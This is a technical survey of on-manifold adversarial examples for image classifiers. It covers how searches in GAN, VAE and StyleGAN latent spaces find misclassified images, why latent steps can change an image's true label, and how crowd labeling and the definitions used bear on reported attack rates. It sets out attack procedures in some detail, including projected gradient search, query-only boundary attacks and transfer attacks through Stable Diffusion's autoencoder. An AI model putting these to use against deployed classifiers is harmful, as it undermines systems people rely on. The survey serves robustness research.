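# On-manifold adversarial examples and label-changing moves in generator latent spaces

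## What a small step in a generator's latent space can change

An on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic image that an image classifier gets wrong, found by moving along the set of realistic images instead of adding noise to pixels. Researchers usually look for such images with a generator, a neural network that turns a short vector of numbers (the latent code) into a picture. They take the code of a picture that the classifier gets right, change the numbers a little, and check the classifier's answer on the new picture. But the same small change can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. The classifier's original answer is then wrong for the new picture, so a changed answer may be correct.

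### Pixel perturbations and the label they keep

An image classifier is a function $f$ that maps an image's pixel values to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the work on this topic uses MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits, for which $f$ takes 784 numbers and returns a digit from 0 to 9.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the first account of adversarial examples for deep networks. For an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$:

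$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition only keeps the $m$ pixel values within the allowed range. For every network and every image they tried, they found a misclassified picture that people can hardly tell from the original. The size of the change alone does not explain the errors. On MNIST, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of the answers correct. Those networks date from 2013, but the problem persists, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

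All of this counts as failure only if the picture still shows what it showed before. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that it does, writing that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Under this assumption, a tester who stays close to a labeled image can reuse its label without anyone looking at the new picture. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) points out that earlier work knew the true labels of perturbed images this way. The assumption can fail even in pixel space if the allowed change is large enough. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change.

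### Generators and their codes

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced one common kind of generator, the generative adversarial network or GAN, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Training involves two networks. The generator $G$ receives a random code $z$ from a fixed distribution, the prior, and outputs an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. They pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

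$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

After training, we need only $G$. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, in which the coordinates of the code are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A plain GAN runs in one direction only, from code to image. The variational autoencoder (VAE) of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, also has an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes that could have produced it. The generator half, which a VAE user calls the decoder, maps codes back to images through $p(x|z)$. Training maximizes

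$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation rewards faithful reconstruction. The KL term, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, penalizes code distributions that differ from the Gaussian prior $p(z)$, so a random draw from the prior should decode to something like a training image.

VAE images tend to be blurry. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, attribute this to the pixel-by-pixel error, which penalizes a slight shift of the image that a person would barely notice. Their VAE-GAN uses one network as both VAE decoder and GAN generator, and compares images through the discriminator's internal features. It produces sharper images and includes an encoder. The encoder is the useful part for robustness testing, because a tester can use it to find the latent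 code of a particular test image and step away from that code.

These designs are old, but recent work still uses latent steps. Latent diffusion models, among the strongest image generators, contain a VAE-type autoencoder and use a diffusion model to learn the distribution of its codes instead of assuming a fixed Gaussian. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts codes inside Stable Diffusion's VAE and decodes them into adversarial images.

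An unconditional generator takes only a latent code $z$, and the class of its output depends on where $z$ lies in the latent space. The user cannot choose the class, as *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) notes. A conditional generator, $G(z,y)$, also takes the intended class $y$; *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) did this for MNIST digits. The class of its output is supposed to depend on $y$, which a latent step does not change. A set of separate generators, one for each class, serves the same purpose, and this report calls it a conditional generator too.

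### Images near a low-dimensional manifold

The word "on-manifold" comes from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that images with $D$ pixels lie on or near a smooth surface (a manifold) of far fewer dimensions than $D$. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments for it. Natural images are sparse, since pixel values drawn at random would in practice never form one. They also vary smoothly, since a slight deformation can turn one natural image into another. Estimates of their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which they vary, are orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

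The estimates are rough, though. For MNIST images of the digit 1, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives an expected range of 8 to 11 dimensions, compared with 784 pixels per image. Seven of the eight estimators it tested returned values between about 8 and 15, and the other returned 85.

Image data probably lie on more than one manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) proposes that there are several disconnected manifolds, each with its own dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) summarizes that evidence as suggesting that images of one class share a connected region and different classes occupy separate ones.

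An unconditional generator's Gaussian latent space is a single connected piece, and a continuous function cannot map a connected space onto a disconnected one. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that if the data are disconnected, such a generator produces images outside the data with positive probability, regardless of training. The same reasoning applies to a latent ball, meaning all codes within a stated distance (the radius) of a given code under a stated norm, because a ball is also connected. If 3s and 5s occupy separate regions of image space, any latent ball that contains codes for both also contains codes for images in neither region.

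### Why a latent step makes no promise about the label

If an unconditional MNIST generator maps a code $z$ to a 3, moving $z$ in a suitable direction turns the 3 into a 5. The two digits can share the top bar and the lower bowl, and differ mostly in whether the upper stroke runs down the right side or the left. As the code moves, the right-hand stroke fades and a left-hand one darkens. Partway along, the image has a bit of both strokes or not enough of either, and a little further on it is a clean 5. Goodfellow and colleagues showed similar transitions in the original GAN paper, where a 1 turns into a 5 and a 7 into a 1 along straight lines between codes.

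How long a step must be to change the class depends on where $z$ lies. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) found that GANs divide the Gaussian latent space into zones, separated by a strip where the generator's gradient is high and the codes map to in-between images. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) offers a reason for the strip to be narrow. Training cannot remove this bad region, but it can shrink it to make sampling from it less likely. If the strip is narrow and the images on either side are far apart, the image must change quickly across it. The image therefore changes fastest per unit of latent distance where the class changes, and a radius too small to change the class in the middle of the 3s may be large enough near their edge.

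A latent bound limits how much the code can change, but the effect on the picture depends on the generator. A pixel bound limits the change in the picture itself, at least crudely. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) state explicitly in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that there is no notion of "perceptual similarity" on the manifold that would keep the label fixed.

Whether a step is a label-changing move (one that changes the generated image's true label) also depends on the task. Larsen and colleagues found latent directions that add eyeglasses or bangs to a face. A step along the eyeglasses direction is a label-changing move for a classifier that detects glasses, but not for one that detects bangs.

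A norm that fixes this would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier with such a distance could label every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known image. The same argument applies to distances between codes, since a latent distance with that property would already sort the generator's output by class.

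If a conditional generator $G(z,y)$ is ideal, every code $z$ gives an image of class $y$, so every latent ball is label-constant, meaning that all its images have the same true label. Real generators fall short of this. Song and colleagues had people check the labels of their generated images, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their class-specific VAE-GANs sometimes produce images off the true manifold, such as an irregular letter "A".

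### The possible outcomes of a step

Suppose the classifier labels the starting image correctly. After a small step in latent space, the classifier's answer may or may not change, and the image may keep its true label, get a different one, or no longer have one.

| | True label stays | True label changes | Image has no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer stays** | Correct stability | Invariance error | Unlabelable, answer kept |
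| **Answer changes** | On-manifold adversarial example | Tracked change, if the new answer is the new label; otherwise a misclassified label change | Unlabelable, answer changed |

Tests that perturb pixels assume that the true label stays the same, so they can score any change in the classifier's answer as a failure. A small step in latent space can change the true label, for example by turning a 3 into a 5. The same scoring would then penalize a classifier that correctly changes its answer to "5" and count one that still answers "3" as robust.

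The cases in the right-hand column are not rare. *Improving Sampling from Generative Autoencoders with Markov Chains* (2016) reports that a path between a one-digit and a two-digit house number passes through a meaningless blur. Sharper generators have a subtler version of the problem. *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (2020) used a GAN and found images that look hand-drawn but are not digits. A classifier with no "none of these" option still has to name a digit, and a tester learns little from whether its answer changes.

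### Three definitions

Tramèr and colleagues make room for such images explicitly. They posit a labeling oracle, in practice a group of people, that gives any input its true label or a garbage class $\bot$:

$$\mathcal{O}:\mathbb{R}^d \to \{1,\dots,C\}\cup\{\bot\}$$

For a correctly classified $x$, an invariance adversarial example is then an image $x^*$ with

$$f(x^*)=f(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\bot, \quad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

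To get the invariance error of the table, put $x=G(z)$ and $x^*=G(z+\zeta)$ and bound the latent step, $\|\zeta\|\le\eta$, instead of the pixel change.

Song and colleagues drop the starting image altogether. Their oracle $o$ has an answer only for a set $L$ of legitimate images, those that look realistic to people. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u=\{x\in L \mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

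An image outside $L$ plays the same part as one that Tramèr and colleagues would send to $\bot$.

Stutz and colleagues keep the starting image, with its label $y$, and replace the human oracle with a probability. An on-manifold adversarial example is a perturbed version $\tilde{x}$ such that

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y|\tilde{x})>p(y'|\tilde{x}) \;\text{ for all } y'\neq y$$

Here $p$ is the true data distribution, which nobody knows for real images. The original class must remain the most probable at the new point.

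The three definitions give different results for the 3 that has become a 5. If the classifier still predicts "3", the image is an unrestricted adversarial example for Song and colleagues and an invariance error for Tramèr and colleagues, provided the step was small enough. Stutz and colleagues count no error, because $f(\tilde{x})$ still equals $y$. If the classifier predicts "8", only Song and colleagues' definition counts an error. If it predicts "5", none of the three does, but only the probability condition excludes this case from Stutz and colleagues' definition, so a test that checks only $f(\tilde{x})\neq y$ will report a failure.

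They also differ on ambiguous images. An image with a 51% chance of being a 3 and a 49% chance of being a 5 has kept the label 3 under Stutz and colleagues' definition, but a group of people might well disagree about it or be unable to choose. Where the data distribution assigns zero probability, as in the gap between two classes, $p(y|\tilde{x})$ is undefined, so their definition doesn't cover a blurred image that falls there.

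The choice affects published results. Stutz and colleagues object to a well-known theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict. The argument uses a toy dataset in which the adversary may change the true label, so some of its "adversarial examples" are not adversarial under Stutz and colleagues' definition.

A latent-ball certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that the classifier gives the same answer for every image generated from a latent ball. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) describes this as every output from a set of inputs falling within one set of outputs. Besides the doubt about whether those images all share the same true label, there is a second doubt if the generator is imperfect. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, which may include images that aren't digits and omit some of the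 ways people write a 3.

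## Searching the latent space for misclassified images

A search for misclassified images picks a latent code, generates the image and queries the classifier, then changes the code and repeats until the classifier's answer differs from the class that the image should show. The search does not determine the image's true label, so a tester has to get it another way, for example by asking people to look at the image. Many published attacks assume the label instead.

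### The choices in a search

The search can start from a real image or from a random code. A real image comes with a label, but the tester first needs a code that reproduces it. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) finds one by adjusting the inputs of StyleGAN, a GAN that makes realistic high-resolution images, until its output resembles the real image. An encoder can instead produce a code in one pass. Either way, the copy differs somewhat from the original. A random code requires no copying, but the only label available is the class the tester gave to a conditional generator.

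How the search changes the latent code depends on how much of the classifier the tester can see. With full access, the search can follow gradients. If the tester sees only the output scores, the search can model how they vary across the latent space and try the most promising codes, as *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) does. Some commercial services return only a final answer. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) search using only that answer.

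Random sampling also works if the classifier can be queried many times. Na and colleagues drew 80,000 random StyleGAN faces and passed them to a classifier trained to recognize 307 celebrities. The classifier matched at least one face to each celebrity. They warn that these faces are not suitable as adversarial examples, because a face classified as a celebrity may really look like that celebrity.

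Finally, the tester can choose whether to limit the step. A hard limit keeps every code inside a ball in latent space. A soft limit penalizes codes outside the ball, so the search can still leave it if the rest of the objective improves by more than the penalty.

| Search | Starts from | Uses | Limit | True label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Random code | Gradients | Soft, on the code | Five crowd workers per image |
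| Poursaeed and colleagues | Random code or real image | Gradients | A few small steps | Three crowd workers per image, for scenes and objects only |
| Na and colleagues | Two real images | Final answer | None, but minimizes latent distance | Closeness to the source image |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | Real image | Gradients of a stand-in classifier | Soft, on the pixels | Label of the original image |
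| Khine and colleagues | Real image | Final answer | None, but minimizes latent distance | Label of the original image |
| Gibson and colleagues | Codes spread over a box | Output scores | Hard, the box | Class given to the generator |

### Projected gradient search in a latent ball

Suppose the classifier correctly labels the image $G(z_0)$ as $y$, and a tester wants the worst image within latent distance $\eta$. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the classifier's loss on image $x$, which grows as its confidence in $y$ falls. The problem is then

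$$\max_{z}\; \ell\big(G(z),y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-z_0\|_2\le\eta$$

The search needs to know how the loss responds to the code. By the chain rule,

$$g_t=\nabla_z\,\ell\big(G(z_t),y\big)=J_G(z_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y)\Big|_{x=G(z_t)}$$

where the matrix $J_G$ holds the rate at which each pixel changes with each coordinate of the code. Ordinary backpropagation through the classifier and then the generator computes this product. The search takes a step of length $\alpha$ uphill, and pulls the result back to the surface of the ball if it has landed outside:

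$$u_t=z_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2},\qquad z_{t+1}=z_0+\min\!\left(1,\frac{\eta}{\|u_t-z_0\|_2}\right)(u_t-z_0)$$

The search repeats this step until the classifier's answer changes or it reaches the step limit, and then usually restarts from another point in the ball. For a ball in the maximum norm, the step uses only the sign of each coordinate of $g_t$, and the projection clips each coordinate to within $\eta$ of its starting value. With a conditional generator, $G(z,y)$ replaces $G(z)$ and $y$ stays fixed.

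This is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard pixel attack, with the generator placed in front of the classifier. Multiplying by $J_G^{\top}$ removes any pixel change that the generator cannot produce to first order, so the noise typical of pixel attacks mostly disappears. It also favors latent directions in which the image changes quickly, and in an unconditional generator those often lead to another class. If $G(z_0)$ is a 3, turning it into a real 5 raises the loss for "3" very effectively, and the formula does not penalize this change.

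A search that finds no failure does not prove that there is none, since gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum.

### Song and colleagues' three terms

Song and colleagues wanted a new image of class $y$ that the classifier takes for class $t$. Their generator came from an auxiliary classifier GAN, which trains a conditional generator $G(z,y)$ together with a second classifier $c$ that predicts the class of both real and generated images. They draw a random code $z^0$ of $m$ coordinates, start at $z=z^0$, and use gradient descent to minimize

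$$L_{\text{fool}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{near}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{class}}$$

The misclassification loss is $L_{\text{fool}}=-\log f(t\mid G(z,y))$, where $f(t\mid x)$ is the attacked classifier's confidence in class $t$. The loss falls to zero as that confidence approaches 1. If any wrong class will do, the search targets the one with the highest current confidence.

The soft limit keeps the code near its random starting point:

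$$L_{\text{near}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\}$$

Each coordinate may move by up to $\varepsilon$ without penalty, and any distance beyond that adds to the loss. The penalty is meant to keep the results varied, since without it the search might end at the same image for each class every time. For the two certified MNIST classifiers discussed below, $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 and $\lambda_1$ was 100. If every coordinate moves 0.1 beyond $\varepsilon$, the penalty is 10, and raising the confidence in $t$ from about 0.00005 to nearly 1 offsets it. Because the penalty is an average, a single coordinate can move much further. In a code of 100 numbers, one coordinate that moves a full unit beyond $\varepsilon$ adds only 1 to the loss. The images found by such a search therefore aren't restricted to a latent ball of radius 0.1.

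The third term, $L_{\text{class}}=-\log c(y\mid G(z,y))$, is meant to keep the image in class $y$. It is small when the auxiliary classifier $c$ assigns high probability to $y$. Song and colleagues hypothesize that $c$ and $f$ make largely unrelated mistakes, so an image that $f$ misclassifies but $c$ assigns to $y$ probably does belong to class $y$.

If the attack has not succeeded after a set number of steps, the algorithm draws a new $z^0$ and starts over. It returns an image only if the classifier misclassifies it.

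The sampling search in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, by Zhao, Dua and Singh, starts from a given image instead. Song and colleagues describe it as mapping the image to a GAN's latent space and looking for adversarial examples near its code. This gives the tester a labeled original to compare with the result. Song and colleagues' own images have no original, and their labels are correct only if the generator produced the class it was given, so they asked people to check the labels.

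### What the crowd workers saw

Song and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers labeled each image, and the team took the majority vote as its true label. A worker saw ten images at a time, each with one button per possible class and an "N/A" button for images that did not look legitimate or did not belong to any class. To check the workers, the team put ordinary MNIST digits through the same process, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

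Song and colleagues then attacked two classifiers with certified defenses, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. These defenses come with a proof that if no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack can succeed on at most 35.0% of images for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. For each classifier, they made 1,000 misclassified images of each digit. The table gives the percentage of these images that the workers assigned to the intended digit.

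| Intended digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier | Kolter and Wong's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

The attack produced thousands of images that look like the intended digit to most workers and fool a classifier with a proof of robustness. Song and colleagues point out that the proof still holds, because it covers only images close to the originals in pixel space.

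Unlike most attack success rates, these percentages depend only on the workers' judgments. Every image in the table fools the classifier, because the algorithm discards the rest, so without the workers the success rate would have been 100% for every digit. The workers rejected 517 of the 1,000 images of 1s for the first classifier and 427 for the second. These account for more than a third of all rejections, although only a tenth of the images are 1s.

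The rates do not separate the rejected images that workers read as another digit from those they could not label. When the classifier answers "7" for an image made as a 1, it is right if the image looks like a 7 but wrong if it looks like a 4. In the second case, the image is an unrestricted adversarial example by Song and colleagues' definition. Their count excludes such images, so it slightly understates the classifier's errors.

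The problem is likely to get worse as classifiers improve. Suppose that 1% of a generator's images show the wrong class, and that the classifier correctly predicts a class other than the intended one for all of them. If the classifier also misclassifies images that do show the intended class, and these make up 9% of all images, then nine in ten disagreements between the predicted and intended class are classifier errors. If they make up only 1%, half of the disagreements are generator errors. An attack that searches for disagreements will find both kinds, so a published attack rate without labels is least trustworthy for the best classifiers. This may explain the result for the digit 1, if the classifiers rarely misclassify a clean 1, but Song and colleagues did not test any explanation.

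Song and colleagues argue that the error should usually be in the classifier rather than the generator. A linear map with independent, bounded random weights is less sensitive, per output, when it has few inputs. A generator has few inputs (the code) and many outputs (the pixels), while a classifier is the reverse, so a small change should cause an error in the classifier first. Song and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and they did not prove that the argument extends to real, nonlinear networks. Their figure of 48.3% is a counterexample, since the workers did not judge most of those disputed 1s to be 1s.

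The majority vote also hides disagreement. All five workers agreed on roughly half of the adversarial images, with some variation between datasets, so many of the "valid" images had at least one dissenter. The 99.6% agreement on ordinary digits shows that the workers were competent and paying attention, but not how reliable their votes are on odd-looking digits.

Song and colleagues chose digits and the male/female labels of celebrity photographs because crowd workers find the classes in other common datasets harder to tell apart. Brown and colleagues made a similar choice in 2018 for their public challenge on unrestricted adversarial examples. According to Poursaeed and colleagues, the challenge uses the task of telling birds from bicycles, which people are unlikely to confuse.

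In a second task, the workers saw an adversarial image next to an ordinary one and had to pick out the synthetic one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the first certified classifier, they picked out Song and colleagues' images 76.8% of the time, and images from a PGD attack with a similar success rate 92.9% of the time. The generated images look more natural than the PGD images, but people can still usually tell that they are synthetic.

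### Why the auxiliary classifier is a weak guard

The MNIST results don't show whether the term $L_{\text{class}}$ could replace the workers, because Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0 in every attack on MNIST. The 86.6%, the 88.8% and the poor results for 1s all come from searches in which only the generator's training and the soft limit constrained the image's class.

Song and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on pixel-level adversarial examples for two other datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity photographs). They used the guard in these attacks, with a weight of 100. Workers confirmed the intended class for 84.2% of the SVHN images and 91.1% of the CelebA images. Song and colleagues did not run the same attacks with the guard off, so its contribution is unknown.

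There are also reasons to expect little from it. The generator was trained with $c$ to produce images that $c$ classifies as $y$. If $c$ classifies some malformed 1s as 1s, that training did not discourage the generator from producing them, and $L_{\text{class}}$ will not penalize them during the search either. $c$ is also a neural network, and the search follows its gradient, so minimizing $L_{\text{class}}$ may raise the confidence of $c$ by finding images that $c$ misclassifies.

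There is some evidence that classifiers make different mistakes. Song and colleagues tested other networks on the MNIST images that had fooled one adversarially trained network and that the workers had confirmed as valid. An ordinary network of a different design got 92.7% of them right, so a second classifier often accepts a valid image that the first one gets wrong. But a guard also has to reject invalid images, and the test contained none because the workers had already removed them.

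### StyleGAN searches

StyleGAN gives a search more to adjust than a single code. A small network turns the latent code into style variables, which control features such as viewpoint and color at each layer of the generator, and separate noise inputs control fine detail. Poursaeed and colleagues update both. For style variables $s$, noise $n$ and a correctly labeled image of class $y$, one step is

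$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s}\,\ell(G(s_t,n_t),y)\big),\qquad n_{t+1}=n_t+\delta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{n}\,\ell(G(s_t,n_t),y)\big)$$

They found it more effective to step toward the class that the classifier considered least likely. The search uses no projection and stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, usually within 10 steps. This indirectly limits how far the search moves, since ten steps of size 0.004 cannot change any style variable by more than 0.04.

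Three crowd workers labeled each of 4,800 adversarial images from LSUN, a dataset of scenes and objects, and could choose "Other". The majority vote matched the original class for 99.7% of the images with changed noise and 98.7% of those with changed style. That is much better than Song and colleagues' result for MNIST. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the generator, because the classes, such as bedrooms and cars, are very different, the search is short, and noise inputs affect only detail.

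The vote that gave 99.2% agreement covered scenes and objects, but not Poursaeed and colleagues' other experiment, which classified faces as male or female. In that experiment, they noticed that the search sometimes removed men's beards and made women's faces more masculine. The classifier should respond to these features, so some of its changed answers may be reasonable.

Na and colleagues attack face classifiers without gradients or scores. They encode two photographs: a source, which the final image should resemble, and a target, whose class the classifier should report. The search starts at the target's code, where the classifier already gives the desired answer, and moves toward the source's code:

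$$\min_{w}\;\|w-w_{\text{source}}\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(w))=y_{\text{target}}$$

A binary search finds the point where the classifier's answer changes. The search then queries nearby codes to estimate which way the boundary faces, and moves along the boundary to a point nearer the source. It keeps only points that get the target answer, so the success rate is always 100%, as the paper acknowledges.

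The attack would have the same success rate against a classifier that never made a mistake. As one person's face changes into another's, either the true label changes or the face stops being recognizable as either person. With a perfect classifier, the search would stop where the face stops being the target person. Whether the attack has found an error therefore depends on how much the final face looks like the source, and no person judged that. Na and colleagues used automatic similarity measures, including one based on a face-recognition network. In the test with 307 celebrities, the similarity rose from 0.665 after 500 queries to 0.819 after 20,000, but there is no threshold for deciding when two faces belong to the same person. They also report that the image is sometimes not a feasible adversarial example even when its latent code is close to the source's.

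### Carrying the label over from a real image

Two attacks from 2026 keep more of the original photograph, which makes it more plausible that its label still applies. Khine and colleagues also see only the classifier's final answer. They encode a real image $x_0$ as $z_s$, search for a code $z$, and add the difference between the two decoded images to the original:

$$x_{\text{final}}=x_0+G(z)-G(z_s)$$

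If $z=z_s$, this returns the original exactly, so errors in the autoencoder's copy mostly cancel. But the generator usually can't produce the resulting image, so a guarantee about every image generated from a latent ball would not cover it.

The original label is more likely to still apply after some attacks than others. One attack was tested against a standard network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. When any wrong answer counted as success, the altered images had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.977 after 1,000 queries, on a scale where 1 means identical. Such a small change is unlikely to alter the class. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, the similarity was 0.701 after 1,000 queries and 0.960 after 10,000. At 0.701, the image has changed enough that someone should check its label.

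*Latent Transfer Attack* starts from a photograph's code in Stable Diffusion's VAE and takes 150 gradient steps to raise the loss of one classifier, the surrogate, to try to fool others. At each step it averages the loss over random resizing and cropping, so that the attack survives ordinary preprocessing. Every tenth step it also smooths the change in the code. A soft penalty discourages changing any pixel by more than $16/255$. With one common surrogate, the attack succeeded against nine classifiers 89.9% of the time on average.

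Each image is assigned the true label of its original photograph, so it matters whether the image stays within the soft pixel limit. If every pixel of an image did, its peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel error, higher for closer copies) would be at least $-20\log_{10}(16/255)\approx 24.0$ decibels. The reported average is 22.3 decibels, so at least some images exceed the limit. The encoder also contributes to the success rate, which was already 10.2% when the photographs were encoded and decoded with no search.

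*Latent Transfer Attack* includes a study in which eight people saw 50 images from each of several attacks, along with 50 untouched photographs, and said whether each image was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of the images from the paper's own attack. They weren't asked what the images showed, so the study measures how noticeable the attack is, not whether it changed what they showed. Whether an edit is noticeable doesn't determine whether it has turned a dog into a wolf. *Latent Transfer Attack* calls the study a directional signal because it was so small.

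The same comparison included DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model to make the adversarial image. People judged 57.0% of its images to be original, far more than for the other attacks, but it fooled the nine classifiers only 51.1% of the time. Diffusion models produce more natural images, so blur will no longer reveal that an image has changed class, and it becomes more important to check whether the image still belongs to its original class. As with the other attacks, people were asked only whether DiffAttack's images were original or modified.

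### Mapping whole regions of failures

Gibson and colleagues search for a varied set of failures that shows where a classifier goes wrong, whereas most searches look for one failure at a time. They give a conditional generator a source class $y$ and choose a wrong class $t$. For each latent code, they compute the classifier's raw score for $t$ minus its highest score for any other class, and count the code as a success if the result is at least zero. The search covers a box of codes around the mean of the Gaussian prior.

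The method is limited to 650 queries for each pair of classes. It fits a statistical model of the score to the codes tried so far, and uses a separate set of codes to correct the model's errors. It then queries codes near the predicted edge of the failures, to find where they begin, and codes well inside that edge, to collect examples. On MNIST it found an average of 174 failures per pair, compared with 1.2 for random sampling. An older query-based method found 226, but they were closer together.

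The true label in all of this is the class that the tester gave the generator. Gibson and colleagues report no human labeling. Their success rate is also very sensitive to labeling errors, because it counts a pair of classes as a success if even one of the 650 images gets the wrong answer. Suppose that the generator, when told to draw a 4, draws a clear 9 once in 1,000 tries. A perfect classifier will call it a 9. Random sampling with 650 queries would then "succeed" against this perfect classifier with probability

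$$1-0.999^{650}\approx 0.48$$

A search for high "9" scores would find such an image more often. We therefore cannot tell from the reported success rates, 95% on MNIST and 100% for an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, which failures are the classifier's and which are the generator's.

Some of the ImageNet images may not be true misclassifications. Gibson and colleagues looked at the images that a classifier labeled as goldfish and found flower petals, feathers and parts of birds alongside orange colors and fin-like shapes. They conclude that the classifier accepts a petal or a feather in place of a fin. That may be right, but an image with this mix of features may also have no clear class, in which case no label would be a good one. Gibson and colleagues explicitly allow that these sets may contain unrealistic images. The stingray images that the classifier labeled as great white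 sharks are better evidence of misclassification, because the team describes them as reasonable pictures of stingrays in open water.

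## Calculating how near a latent code lies to another class

If the codes come from a standard Gaussian, a tester can calculate, without generating any images, the minimum share of them that lies close to another class. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a formula for this that needs only the share of codes in each class. With ten equally common classes, at least 43% of codes lie within 0.3 of a code for another class, and at least 89% lie within 1. These distances are short compared with the length of a code, which is typically about 10 in 100 dimensions.

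### The theorem

Take a generator $G$ and any function $f$ that assigns each image to one of $K$ classes. Together they divide the latent space into $K$ regions, one for each class. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a random code lands in region $i$. The distance from a code $z$ to the nearest other class is

$$\rho(z)=\min_{\zeta}\|\zeta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(z+\zeta))\neq f(G(z))$$

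Write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. The theorem, in its latent-space version, is

$$\Pr\big(\rho(z)\le\eta\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\Phi(a_i+\eta)-\Phi(a_i)\big],\qquad a_i=\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$$

Fawzi and colleagues' main result is about distances between images, so it requires a smooth generator, one for which a short latent step changes the image by a limited amount. They remark that the latent version doesn't need this assumption. Its distance is measured between codes, and the generator only determines which class each code belongs to. A generator that jumps abruptly from 3s to 5s has the same bound as one that changes gradually, if the class shares are the same.

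### Why a flat boundary is the best case

In one two-dimensional example, random latent codes are dense in the middle and thin out in every direction. A straight line through the middle puts half of the codes on each side, and 24% of all codes lie within 0.3 of the line. A circle around the middle can also enclose half of the codes, but 34% of all codes lie within 0.3 of its edge.

No other shape does better than the straight line. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson and, independently, Borell proved in the 1970s. In more dimensions, the best shape is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a region $A$ contains a share $\Phi(a)$ of the codes, and $A_\eta$ is the region plus everything within distance $\eta$ of it, then

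$$\Pr(z\in A_\eta)\ge\Phi(a+\eta)$$

with equality for a half-space. The half-space case is easy to check. Only the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that coordinate is a standard Gaussian number, so growing the region by $\eta$ just moves the cutoff from $a$ to $a+\eta$.

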